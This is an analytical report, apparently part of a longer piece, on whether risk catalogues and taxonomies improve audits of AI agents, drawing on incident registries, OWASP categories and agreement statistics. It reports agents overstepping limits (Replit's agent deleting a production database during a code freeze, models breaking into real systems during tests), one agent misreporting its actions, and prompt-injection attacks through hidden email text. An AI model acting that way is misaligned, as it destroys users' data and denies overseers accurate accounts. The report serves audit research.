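A later, fuller analysis of what appears to be the same experiment gives more detail. Fifteen professionals from Italian air traffic companies had two days to assess a plan for a remote control tower, from which an operator would direct aircraft at a distant airport using cameras and other sensors. The researchers supplied the list of assets to protect, and each participant worked alone to identify threats and choose controls. The researchers divided them like this:

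| | With a catalogue | Without a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge | 4 people | 5 people |
| No security knowledge | 6 people | 0 people |

Independent industry experts rated each person's threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Among people with security knowledge, those with a catalogue scored higher than those without, with *p* = 0.02 for threats and *p* = 0.03 for controls. A *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the catalogues made no difference. With groups of four and five, the lowest *p*-value an exact two-sided test on ranks can give is about 0.016, so almost everyone with a catalogue must have scored higher than almost everyone without one. The effect is large, but it comes from nine people and one scenario.

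The evidence for the main result about non-experts is weaker. The later analysis compared the six non-experts who had catalogues with the five security experts who had none. It tested for both a difference and equivalence, defined as a gap of less than 0.7 points on the five-point scale. It found evidence of neither and reported the comparison as inconclusive. With so few people, it could easily have missed a considerable gap.

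More importantly, no non-experts worked without a catalogue (the empty cell in the table), so the experiment can't show that catalogues helped them. The non-experts may have done reasonably well because they knew air traffic control, or because the method came with a step-by-step tutorial.

The ratings also don't measure how many problems people missed. The researchers sensibly chose not to count threats, because participants could have copied any number from the catalogue, relevant or not. But a rating of 4 required only that the threats and controls were specific to the scenario, so someone could earn it and still overlook the most dangerous threat. The three raters agreed only moderately, at 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

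### A short catalogue against a long one

*Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) describes a companion experiment in which 18 master's students who knew nothing about air traffic control worked in pairs on the remote tower. Five pairs used a catalogue written for air traffic management, with 32 threats in 155 pages and links from each threat to suitable controls. The other four used a general catalogue from the German government, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages.

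The quality of their results didn't differ, but the students with the shorter, specific catalogue found it more useful. Nine pairs are too few to show that the catalogues work equally well, and the later analysis could not establish equivalence at the usual 5% level. Every pair had a catalogue, so this experiment can't show whether using either one was better than using none.

Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, concludes that catalogues can affect both how well a method works and how useful people think it is. The students' results are a reason to measure these separately. A survey in which auditors praise a risk list would be weak evidence that they miss fewer problems when they use it.

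Some of the professionals struggled with the general catalogue. A participant without a catalogue saw neighbours get lost in its pages and keep returning to the same two or three items. Adding hundreds of rows to a risk list might fill gaps in its categories without leading anyone to run more kinds of test.

Reusable security knowledge doesn't always help. Yskout and colleagues (2015) gave designers with limited security expertise a set of security patterns, which are standard solutions to common security problems. The designers who used them did not produce more secure software. The patterns were solutions rather than a list of risks, but the result still weakens the case for generalizing from the nine air traffic professionals.

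### Fraud checklists and software inspections

Financial auditors have used lists of warning signs for decades, but experiments on these lists have had less encouraging results. Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, had auditors assess the risk of fraud with or without a questionnaire of warning signs. The auditors who used it considered a wider and more uniform set of signs. The questionnaire made no difference when the case contained no fraud, but auditors without it assessed the risk better when fraud was present.

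Asare and Wright (2004) found something similar in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*. They gave 69 auditors a case from a real fraud. Those with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Auditors given a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures, planned less effective tests for fraud than those without one.

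A checklist can therefore make an assessment more complete but less accurate. One plausible reason is that even a fraudulent company lacks most of the signs on a long list, and the many reassuring answers make the few alarming ones seem less serious. Similarly, an auditor who finds that an AI agent can send money without approval might take that finding less seriously after recording no problems on the next nine items.

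Software inspection allows a more direct test, because researchers can hand reviewers a document with known faults and count how many they find. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had graduate students review software requirements with no set method, a checklist, or a detailed procedure for finding one class of fault. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than those with no set method. Reviewers with a procedure found about 35% more faults, and concentrating on one class didn't make them worse at finding the others. Later replications haven't always found the same advantage.

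### What might explain the different results

Expertise explains some of the pattern. The security professionals who benefited from a catalogue could judge which entries applied to a control tower, and experts in interviews said they used catalogues mainly as a final check. Experts also overlook fewer of the problems that a list omits. Lists may therefore help experts more than they help beginners, and cause experts to miss less, even though people often write lists for beginners.

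But the fraud auditors were professionals too, and checklists made them worse. Fraud is rare, so an auditor can work for years without seeing a clear case and may not learn which warning signs matter most. Agent auditors could be in the same position. Someone who knows web security well may never have seen an agent corrupt its own memory over several weeks, and will be a beginner at checking for that risk.

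The kind of judgment also matters. The security analysts had to list threats, so each relevant entry in the catalogue could add to their answer. The fraud auditors had to combine many signs into one overall risk rating, which irrelevant entries could skew. A list might therefore help an agent auditor think of tests but make the same auditor's overall verdict less accurate.

The instructions in a list seem to matter more than how specific the list is. The students did about as well with a list of 32 air traffic threats as with a list of 621 general ones. In the software inspections, a procedure helped but a checklist did not. "Agent Goal Hijack" is a checklist entry, while "Put an instruction in an email, an attachment and a calendar invitation, and see whether the agent follows any of them" is closer to a procedure. Two auditors who follow it will at least run the same tests.

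Finally, none of the favourable results comes from a search for new problems. The air traffic catalogues listed threats that specialists already knew about, and the raters had no special interest in threats outside them. The fault-tree experiments, by contrast, studied the effect of missing branches. Because agents are new, an auditor should expect some failures that nobody has listed yet, so the warning from the fault-tree experiments deserves more weight for agents than for, say, a login page.

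### Studies of people and models that examine AI systems

The recent AI studies below come close to testing list-guided auditing, but none isolates the effect of a list on how many problems people find.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes a before-and-after study with 21 people who had hands-on experience of AI. Each chose an AI product and, without help, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then looked through past incidents involving AI, discussed some of them with a chatbot interviewer, and revised their diagrams if they felt their approach had changed. The first diagrams are a useful record of what people think of unaided. But the study had no comparison group that revised its diagrams without the incidents or the chatbot, and many people improve a diagram when they return to it. The study also used incidents instead of a category list, so even a clear improvement wouldn't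 show that ten named categories help.

*EvoRiskBench* (2026) tested labelling by asking 20 volunteers with backgrounds such as agent security and red teaming (attacking a system to test it) to classify 11 scenarios without seeing the intended labels. Six scenarios concerned how a risk enters an agent, and five concerned its effect. Agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects.

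These scores are high, probably partly because the categories keep entry points and effects separate. OWASP's agentic list mixes the two, and classification theory predicts that people will disagree about how to sort items when that happens. The study did not include a mixed list for comparison. It also used scenarios its designers considered representative, so real findings would probably be harder to sort.

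The volunteers' opinions were a poor guide to how they performed. They rated the effect categories clearer than the entry-point categories (4.51 against 4.24 out of 5) and more distinct (4.18 against 3.91), yet they agreed with each other less when using them. All of them said the entry-point categories covered the risks well, and 95% said the same of the effect categories. The fault-tree results are a good reason to discount those answers, because the volunteers had to notice what a list left out.

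*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) uses a better method for finding category gaps. Participants classified scenarios of workplace agents going wrong under three taxonomies, and could choose "no good fit" for any of them. That option distinguishes people who can't decide between two suitable categories from people who can't find one. The scenarios included real incidents, and the researchers used none of them to build their own taxonomy. But the participants were given problems that someone had already found, so the method can measure gaps in a list but not whether the list helps anyone find problems.

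In *RiskRAG* (2025), participants read a report on an AI model, wrote an email about it and rated it against an ordinary model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. They gave the RiskRAG report significantly higher marks for covering a wide range of risks and for offering clear ways to reduce them. The difference in how easy the explanations were to understand (4.17 against 3.75) was not significant. Readers evidently like broad coverage, which gives vendors a reason to provide it, but the ratings don't show that anyone spotted a problem they would otherwise have missed.

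Automated auditors are easier to test, since a language model can judge the same record of an agent's actions with and without a list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, a tool that builds a failure taxonomy from an agent's own records and gives it to a model that checks the agent's work. The full taxonomy scored 3.3 percentage points higher than a flat list of the failure codes on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require mathematical theorems, and 1.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Neither difference was statistically conclusive. Both results also compare ways of organising a list, so testing whether lists help auditors would require a comparison with a judge that has no list.

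*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building categories from an agent's own records, but its author concedes that no controlled result shows this improves an agent. The common advice to start with at least a hundred records is also untested. The author's first taxonomy left out the failures that dominated the project's records, although public taxonomies covered related categories. A private list can therefore have gaps, which a public list can sometimes reveal.

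### An experiment that would settle more of the question

To test whether a list makes auditors miss faults outside it, researchers could plant ten faults in an agent, one for each category, and give different auditors versions of the list with different categories removed. Each fault would then be on the list for some auditors and off it for others, so researchers could compare how often the two groups find the same fault. Only comparing auditors who have a list with auditors who don't would leave some doubt, because the faults outside the list might be harder to find.

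A control group would get no categories and would instead spend the same amount of time reading general advice on testing. All auditors would have the same number of hours and access to the working agent. Each group would include both experienced agent testers and people from other fields, which would cover the combination missing from the air traffic experiment. Judges who didn't know each auditor's group would score plain descriptions of the findings, with the category labels removed, and count false alarms separately.

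The groups would have to be much larger than in the catalogue experiments. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

*n* = 16*s*²/*d*²

where *s* is the typical spread between individuals and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If auditors' detection rates vary by about 20 percentage points and a difference of 15 points matters, each group needs about 29 people. With five people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 36 points.

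This experiment would be cheap to run with automated auditors, because researchers could test the same model hundreds of times with each version of the list. But a model might respond to missing rows quite differently from a person, so experiments on models could replace experiments on people only for audits that models carry out.

The experiment would produce two numbers that an audit firm could use. Let *g* be the gain in detecting listed faults and *l* the loss in detecting unlisted ones, both in percentage points. If a share *u* of an agent's serious faults is off the list, the list helps overall when

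(1 − *u*) × *g* > *u* × *l*, or *u* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

With a gain of 20 points and a loss of 30, the list is worth using if fewer than 40% of serious faults are missing from it. If the missing faults do twice as much damage on average, the limit falls to 25%.

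## How recorded agent failures fit the categories

Whether a list helps overall depends on what share of serious faults it leaves out, which nobody has measured directly. Records of real failures are the closest substitute. They are incomplete, because people only write up failures they notice and are willing to admit. But they do show how well real failures fit the categories when someone has to sort them.

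### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates before merging 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source that the team could open and a quotation from it that establishes the event. The team excluded another 52 leads from the counts that lacked such a source.

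One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't report inter-rater agreement. They were right not to, because someone who sees "Tool Misuse" beside a record will tend to ask whether that label is wrong, and is more likely to accept it than to choose it independently from ten.

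Their employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest that could affect what they collected and how they coded it.

The registry includes events that hurt someone and events that only showed what an attacker could do:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
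| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two rows hold 59% of the records but under 3% of the harm. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let outsiders steal data by email, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Most of the 487 records are security research, so calling them all "incidents" is misleading.

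Even finding agent failures depends on how other people labelled them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a search of two general incident databases with 3,754 records in total. Many relevant titles don't mention an agent, so the researchers also searched for 98 agent products by name and for records tagged "agentic". They found 979 candidates, then checked a random 280 of the other 2,775 records to see what they had missed.

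### 964 labels for 451 records

Kumar and colleagues mapped every record to OWASP's agentic list. They marked 36 as outside its scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. The other 451 all have at least one OWASP category, and 350 of them have more than one. There are 964 assignments in total, so the average is

964 / 451 = 2.14 categories per record.

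Only 101 records have a single category. The other 350 share 863 assignments, or about 2.5 each.

In a chart showing the share of the 451 records in each category, the bars add up to 214% because a record can be in more than one category. Each bar can be accurate, but adding two together may count some records twice.

Dividing by 964 instead would make the bars add up to 100%, but each category's share would then depend on how many other labels the auditor assigns. If ten findings all involve tool misuse and have no other label, Tool Misuse accounts for 100% of the labels. If the auditor adds a second category to each finding, the Tool Misuse share falls to 50%, although the agent misuses its tools just as often.

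The same double counting can distort an audit report. Suppose two firms find the same 20 problems in an agent. One firm gives each problem a single label and reports 20 entries. The other applies as many labels per problem as the registry does and reports 43. A buyer who compares the totals will think the second firm examined a much worse agent or did a much better job. After the developer fixes one problem, the second firm may report improvements in three categories. Counting distinct findings before attaching labels avoids most of this distortion.

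Deciding what counts as one event can also be hard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this among the field's unsolved questions, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The registry gives a whole campaign one record, however many victims it has. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the registry's rule, this incident would probably get one record, the same as a single agent deleting one person's emails.

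### Why every record found a category

Every record within the list's scope has an OWASP category. This is weak evidence that ten categories are enough, because the labeling method made full coverage very likely. Kumar and colleagues wrote rules that assign categories based on other fields in a record, such as how the trouble started. For 175 of the 451 records (39%), these rules supplied all the labels. Another 271 kept at least one label from the curator, and 5 have a label that someone set by hand to override the rules.

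The definitions also make it easy to map every failure to a category. Tool Misuse covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely *within* its privileges, and Rogue Agent covers one that behaves harmfully or deceptively *outside* its intended function or authorised scope. One of the two will fit nearly every case in which an agent does harm with a tool, but that fit doesn't show how to prevent the next failure.

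Conventional security has a more extreme case. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) examines an automated database that links software flaws to attackers' techniques through a chain of official crosswalks. A CVE is a public entry for one known flaw, and ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour against ordinary computer systems. The chain assigns at least one technique to 88.3% of the flaws from 2024. But 53% of the labelled flaws get the same technique, tricking a computer into running the wrong program by changing where it looks for programs. That is surely not how half of all software flaws work. The researchers refused to train their own classifier on these labels.

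Some classifiers must assign every incident to a category, even when none fits. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared automatic labels with a person's labels for 1,200 incidents. About 38% of the incidents, roughly 456, belonged to none of the 20 candidate risks for the LLM list. The baseline classifier never outputs "out of scope", so it put all of these in the wrong categories. One of the newer models in the comparison correctly labelled about half of them out of scope.

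A single missing category can have a large effect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used two taxonomies to sort the risks that developers mention in the documentation of their AI models. Under the first, 37% of the risks went into a category for safety failures and limitations, and 44% went into discrimination and toxicity. The second has no category for safety failures and limitations, so risks that fit nowhere else ended up under representation and toxicity, which received more than 62%. A reader who saw only the second result would greatly overestimate how much developers worry about toxicity. A language model did the sorting, so the result doesn't show how people would sort the risks, but it is what one would expect if risks that don't fit go into the nearest category.

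### Failures without an attacker

The 92 no-adversary failures make up 19% of the registry and 47% of its records of real harm. But the registry includes physical machines as well as software, and Kumar and colleagues' tables show that a system that uses generative AI took the harmful action in only 38 of the 92. In another 44, the system that acted doesn't use generative AI, and in the remaining 10 the AI did not act at all.

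The 38 cases are the ones relevant to an audit of language-model agents, and 34 of them did real harm. Those 34 had no attacker, and they make up about 42% of the registry's 81 harmful records in which a generative system acted.

Wang and colleagues found a much higher share. They collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept the 199 in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Of the 72 that caused harm in the real world, 62 (86%) involved no attacker, whereas 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers did involve one. Security research alone would therefore give readers almost the opposite picture of agents from the one they would get from real losses.

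The two catalogues differ partly because their rules differ. Wang and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, while the registry counts real attacks alongside other harm. Neither catalogue can show how often agents fail in use. A company may also find a deletion harder to hide than a quiet theft of data, which would raise the recorded share of accidents.

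Press reports can also blame the wrong party. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records and found that sources contradicted 2 more. In one of these, a headline reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

Four causes account for 61 of the 72 real-world harms:

- **Wrong target (23):** the agent acted on the wrong folder, recipient, amount or environment.
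- **Unchecked authority (21):** the agent could take a drastic step that would normally need a person's approval or a limit.
- **Goal overreach (10):** the agent left the scope of its task.
- **Instruction disregard (7):** the agent broke an explicit rule from its user.

None of these is the name of an OWASP category. In one case, an assistant shortened its record of a long conversation to save space and lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without carrying them out. It then deleted more than 200 emails. An auditor could file this under Memory and Context Poisoning because the agent's memory did fail, but nobody poisoned it. Tool Misuse fits too, but an engineer who saw only that label would have no reason to look at the agent's memory.

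### A gap in the list or a gap in the tests

Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow hostile instructions in the data their tools return. It has 1,054 cases, which come from combining 17 tools with 62 attacks. All 1,054 start with an attacker. They correspond to three of the registry's twelve surfaces, meaning the kinds of system where trouble can occur:

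| Surface | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Web-browsing agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine | 0 | 0% |

Even a count of three surfaces may be too high, because Kumar and colleagues assigned them by considering where each tool would appear in practice, but all the cases run in one generic test program. InjecAgent is meant to test one kind of attack, so this narrow coverage is a problem only if somebody treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general.

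EvoRiskBench is a broader benchmark with the same limitation. Its 450 tasks cover nine ways for risk to enter an agent and five kinds of effect, but they include only attacks that arrive through hostile content. An agent could resist all of these attacks and still delete the wrong folder during a routine task.

These gaps are in the tests, and judging by the registry, the OWASP list often doesn't share them. Only 36 records are outside the list's scope, so at least 56 of the 92 no-adversary failures have an OWASP category. Tool Misuse, as the registry defines it, doesn't require an attacker, so an auditor who tests it only by planting hostile instructions is choosing to leave out accidents.

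| Failure | Does a category fit? | Would a planted instruction reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes an agent send out customer records | Yes, Agent Goal Hijack | Yes |
| An agent wipes a live database while checking a bug fix | Yes, Tool Misuse, though loosely | No |
| An agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier | Only if "unsafe" tool use includes honest mistakes | No |

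These cases need different remedies. In the second, a new category won't help unless somebody also writes a test for it. In the third, a tester could easily write the test but might struggle to report the result.

The gap in tests could outweigh the benefit of using a list. Suppose, hypothetically, that a list helps auditors find 20 percentage points more of the faults it covers but makes them miss 30 points more of the others. It stops being worth using once 40% of serious faults are outside it. If auditors use the list only to plan attacks, the share of recorded harm that involved no adversary gives a rough idea of what they leave out, and that share is above 40% in both catalogues. This is too large to ignore, even though recorded harms are not a sample of the faults in any one agent.

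Tests without attackers are practical. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations, each with the hazard reported as the cause, such as a test database that was also the live one. Nearly all had a matched version without the hazard. In the 48 simulations with no attacker, five current models caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the matched versions. All five did worse on these than on the simulations of hostile instructions, where they caused harm in 0% to 28% of runs. Running the whole set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Because the simulations are based on reported incidents, they can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has reported.

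### Two hard cases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, which was using it to build software. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent had credentials for the live database, and it later misreported what it had done.

In the second case, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during its security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, described further unintended actions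 on real websites.

The table applies the registry's working definitions of OWASP's categories to both cases. The judgments in the last two columns are open to argument.

| Category | Evidence it requires | Replit | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Tool Misuse | Unsafe use of a legitimate tool, within the agent's privileges | Fits, if "privileges" means what the credentials allowed | Fits, if "privileges" means what the connection allowed |
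| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Abuse of credentials or inherited access | Arguable, since the agent had more access than it needed | Depends on how the model got in |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where it should not, or escapes a sandbox | Doubtful, since the agent's job was to run commands | Arguable, since the sandbox was already open |
| Rogue Agents | Harm or deception outside the authorised scope | Fits, because the user had forbidden changes | Fits, because the tests covered only simulated targets |

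The disagreement about Replit is over whether an agent's "privileges" are what the software allows or what the user allows. Replit's agent exceeded only the second, so two careful auditors could agree on every fact and still choose different categories.

OWASP used Replit as its example of a Rogue Agent, and the agent's false account of its actions supports that choice. But Wang and colleagues' simulation suggests a more ordinary explanation. In the simulation, an agent must fix a search feature during a code freeze. The project's tests rebuild a table in the live database each time they run, so an agent that checks its fix in the usual way destroys 1,206 records. Current models did this in about half of the runs. The records survived in all 15 runs of a version with a temporary database.

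Wang and colleagues didn't have Replit's logs, so their simulation can't prove that events there followed the same course. The real agent may have been more disobedient than the simulated ones. Still, engineers who read "Rogue Agent" might spend weeks working on the model's behaviour, when a separate test database would have saved the records.

Rogue Agents is also the best single category for the security tests, because the models went further than they should have. But the people who set up the tests had also left a connection open, and no category on the agentic list is specifically about a badly configured test environment. An auditor who files the case under Rogue Agents will need to record that mistake somewhere else to keep it in the totals.

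Wang and colleagues separate such cases slightly better with their own categories. They put 21 of the 30 incidents from developers' test environments under goal overreach, which means that the agent exceeded its scope but doesn't imply that it turned against anyone.

### How often people choose the same label

Two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so a raw percentage overstates how much they share an understanding of the categories. Suppose two auditors sort the same 100 findings into two categories:

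| | Auditor B: Goal Hijack | Auditor B: Tool Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A: Goal Hijack** | 70 | 10 |
| **Auditor A: Tool Misuse** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 findings. But each of them chooses Goal Hijack 80% of the time, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

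If both auditors had used the two categories equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

Correcting for chance agreement can change which of two labels looks more reliable. Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel their 72 real-world harms without seeing the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases (92%) and on the root cause in 55 (76%). Yet kappa was slightly lower for the attacker (0.68) than for the root cause (0.70), because most cases have no attacker and a guess of "none" would usually be right. The same model had earlier settled disagreements between the original labellers, so the check wasn't fully independent.

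Agreement is highest on clear-cut material. In *EvoRiskBench*, 20 volunteers sorted 11 chosen scenarios with an overall agreement of 0.841 on a version of kappa for groups, and their most common answer was the intended one for every scenario. All of them rated the coverage as good, but only 75% said that no entry point was obviously missing. People evidently judge coverage more favorably when asked about it in general than when asked to name what is missing.

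Agreement was lower when two assessors examined real projects. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, had them score 15 controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). The framework is based on MITRE ATLAS and specifies which files an assessor may use as evidence for each control. The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. Given how often each of them used each score, chance would produce 32%, so

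κ = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

Their scores were within one level of each other in 29 of the 30 cases. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit it gives. Huang and colleagues conclude that the differences would have little effect on their final results.

But a difference of one level can determine whether a control is counted as present. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave a higher score, so they would still have disagreed in 7 of the 30 cases if they had recorded only whether each control was present. Many disagreements concerned practices that a project described in its documentation but had no file to show it enforced. Clear control names won't prevent these disagreements if one assessor accepts the description and the other wants proof.

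None of these figures is for OWASP's agentic list. The nearest evidence is for its LLM list, and it is discouraging. Lambros and Wilson classified 46 agent incidents that a separate OWASP group had collected, and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. In their main collection, about 93% of the incidents that the classifier put under prompt injection belonged there, but only 13% of those it put under vector and embedding weaknesses did.

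They attribute the variation to how distinct each category is from similar ones. For example, attackers often expose an agent's hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can involve both categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of their candidate categories because it is false, someone is using it as a weapon, and it is a video. Better auditor training wouldn't remove that overlap.

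### Labels on ordinary software flaws

Security companies have attached standard labels to attacks and flaws for much longer than anyone has audited agents, and they still disagree a great deal.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared how three commercial attack-detection products label the same threats. They found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two of the products had rules for. The products agreed completely on one of these threats, and for 19 of them no two products shared any ATT&CK technique.

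Part of this disagreement is reasonable, since a criminal group does many things and two products may detect different ones. But the products also labelled identical behaviour differently. Two had almost the same rule for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses, but one labelled it as an attacker controlling the computer and the other as an attacker stealing data, so an investigator's theory of the crime would depend on which product the company had bought.

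MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that such variety might not be a problem and could even be good. That is plausible for an experienced analyst who reads the rule itself, but much less so for a buyer who sees only that both products cover a technique.

Databases of software flaws have similar trouble with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of weakness. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compares the US National Vulnerability Database with the one kept by the software company Red Hat. When both databases give a flaw a CWE label, the labels differ 44.3% of the time. Some of these labels differ only in detail, because one database may choose a broad type of weakness and the other a narrower type within it.

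In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) built an automated tool to separate real errors from such differences by examining the code and the fix for each flaw. They ran it on 15,556 flaws in the national database. The database's label matched the tool's exactly for 49.7% of them and was a defensible alternative for another 31.4%. The tool picks the exact type only 85% of the time, so some of the mismatches are probably its own mistakes. The label contradicted the evidence for 564 flaws (3.6%), and people who reviewed these by hand confirmed 434 as errors.

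Defensible alternatives were more than eight times as common as clear errors in these results, so it would be wrong to treat every disagreement as a mistake. But defensible alternatives can still make a count inaccurate, because a company that counts one type of weakness will miss every case that somebody reasonably filed under another.

One common error was to label the consequence instead of the cause. In an example from Nong and colleagues, a program encrypted messages using numbers that should never repeat but sometimes could, which allowed an attacker to recover a secret key. The database listed this as exposure of sensitive information, which described the result, but a developer needed to know about the repeated numbers to prevent it. If a hostile email causes a leak of customer records, an auditor who files the leak under sensitive information disclosure makes the same choice.

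A simple search and replace could not fix these errors, because the 434 confirmed cases needed 384 different corrections, about 95% of which occurred only once. Labels for severe flaws were no more reliable than labels for moderate ones. The organisation that assigned a label was the best indicator of its quality, so a buyer comparing agent audits might learn more from who labelled the findings than from the labels themselves.

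The agent studies with high agreement therefore probably show what agreement is possible under good conditions, with few categories, clean examples and one principle at a time. OWASP's agentic list is much shorter than ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques when Virkud and colleagues studied it, and the shorter list should help auditors agree. But OWASP's categories overlap, and auditors have to apply them to real evidence rather than clean examples.

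### Risks that people name and harms that occur

A list of risks also depends on who writes it. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers mention when they document their models, the risks in a large collection of research, and the incidents in a database built from news reports. Each figure is a category's share of the risks or incidents in one source.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
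|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Both groups mention malicious use and misinformation less often than the incidents would suggest. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. Developers concentrate on problems they can see while testing a model, such as bias and poor performance. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find it harder to predict harms that depend on what other people do with a model.

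The comparison has weaknesses. Developers copy a lot of their documentation, and 96% of the risk sections in the sample were exact duplicates. Rao and colleagues included the repeated risks, so the first column partly reflects how often developers copied a text. News reports capture scams better than gradual job losses, so the low figure for social and economic harm doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it. The study also covers AI models in general, most of which are not agents.

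The gap seems to run the other way for agents. Developers who document models say little about people with bad intentions, while security specialists who study agents demonstrate almost only deliberate attacks and rarely cover accidents. Each group names the problems that its own work brings up. Before showing any list of risks, an audit team could therefore ask people outside security, such as the staff who correct the agent's refunds, what goes wrong.

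## What coverage scores measure

A tool can score 100% for coverage and still miss the accidents behind much of the recorded harm from agents. The score is a fraction, and whoever calculates it chooses which items to count, how well a tool must handle an item to get credit, and whether to give some items more weight than others.

### Three choices behind one percentage

Suppose a scorer gives each item on a list a score *s* for how well a tool deals with it and a weight *w* for how much it matters. The scorer also sets a threshold *t* that *s* must reach. Then

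coverage = (total *w* of the items with *s* ≥ *t*) / (total *w* of all the items)

A hypothetical company has an agent that reads email and issues refunds. A testing tool scores 2 on a risk if it has a specific test for that risk, 1 if it has only a general check, and 0 if it has neither.

| Risk | Tool's score | Events a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email | 2 | 1 | $30,000 |
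| Access far wider than the task needs | 1 | 0.5 | $40,000 |
| Poisoned memory | 1 | 0.1 | $50,000 |
| Forged messages from other agents | 2 | 0, since the agent works alone | None |
| Refund to the wrong customer, with no attacker | 0 | 90 | $500 |

The tool's coverage could then be any of these:

| Items counted | Score needed | Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except wrong refunds | 1 | Equal | 100% |
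| All five | 1 | Equal | 80% |
| All five | 1 | Expected yearly loss | 55% |
| All five | 2 | Equal | 40% |
| All except forged messages | 2 | Equal | 25% |
| All five | 1 | Events a year | 2% |

Every figure is correct. The seller can reach 100% by calling wrong refunds a reliability problem, which a security tool doesn't claim to address.

An insurer would probably prefer the 55%. Weighting by loss also makes the score harder to inflate. The score doesn't change if the company adds a risk that can't apply to its agent, or if it splits one risk into two, because the halves share the original's losses. But weighting doesn't reveal missing risks. If the company leaves out the refund row, the score weighted by loss is also 100%. The company also has to estimate the losses, which is hard for a technology this new.

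### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

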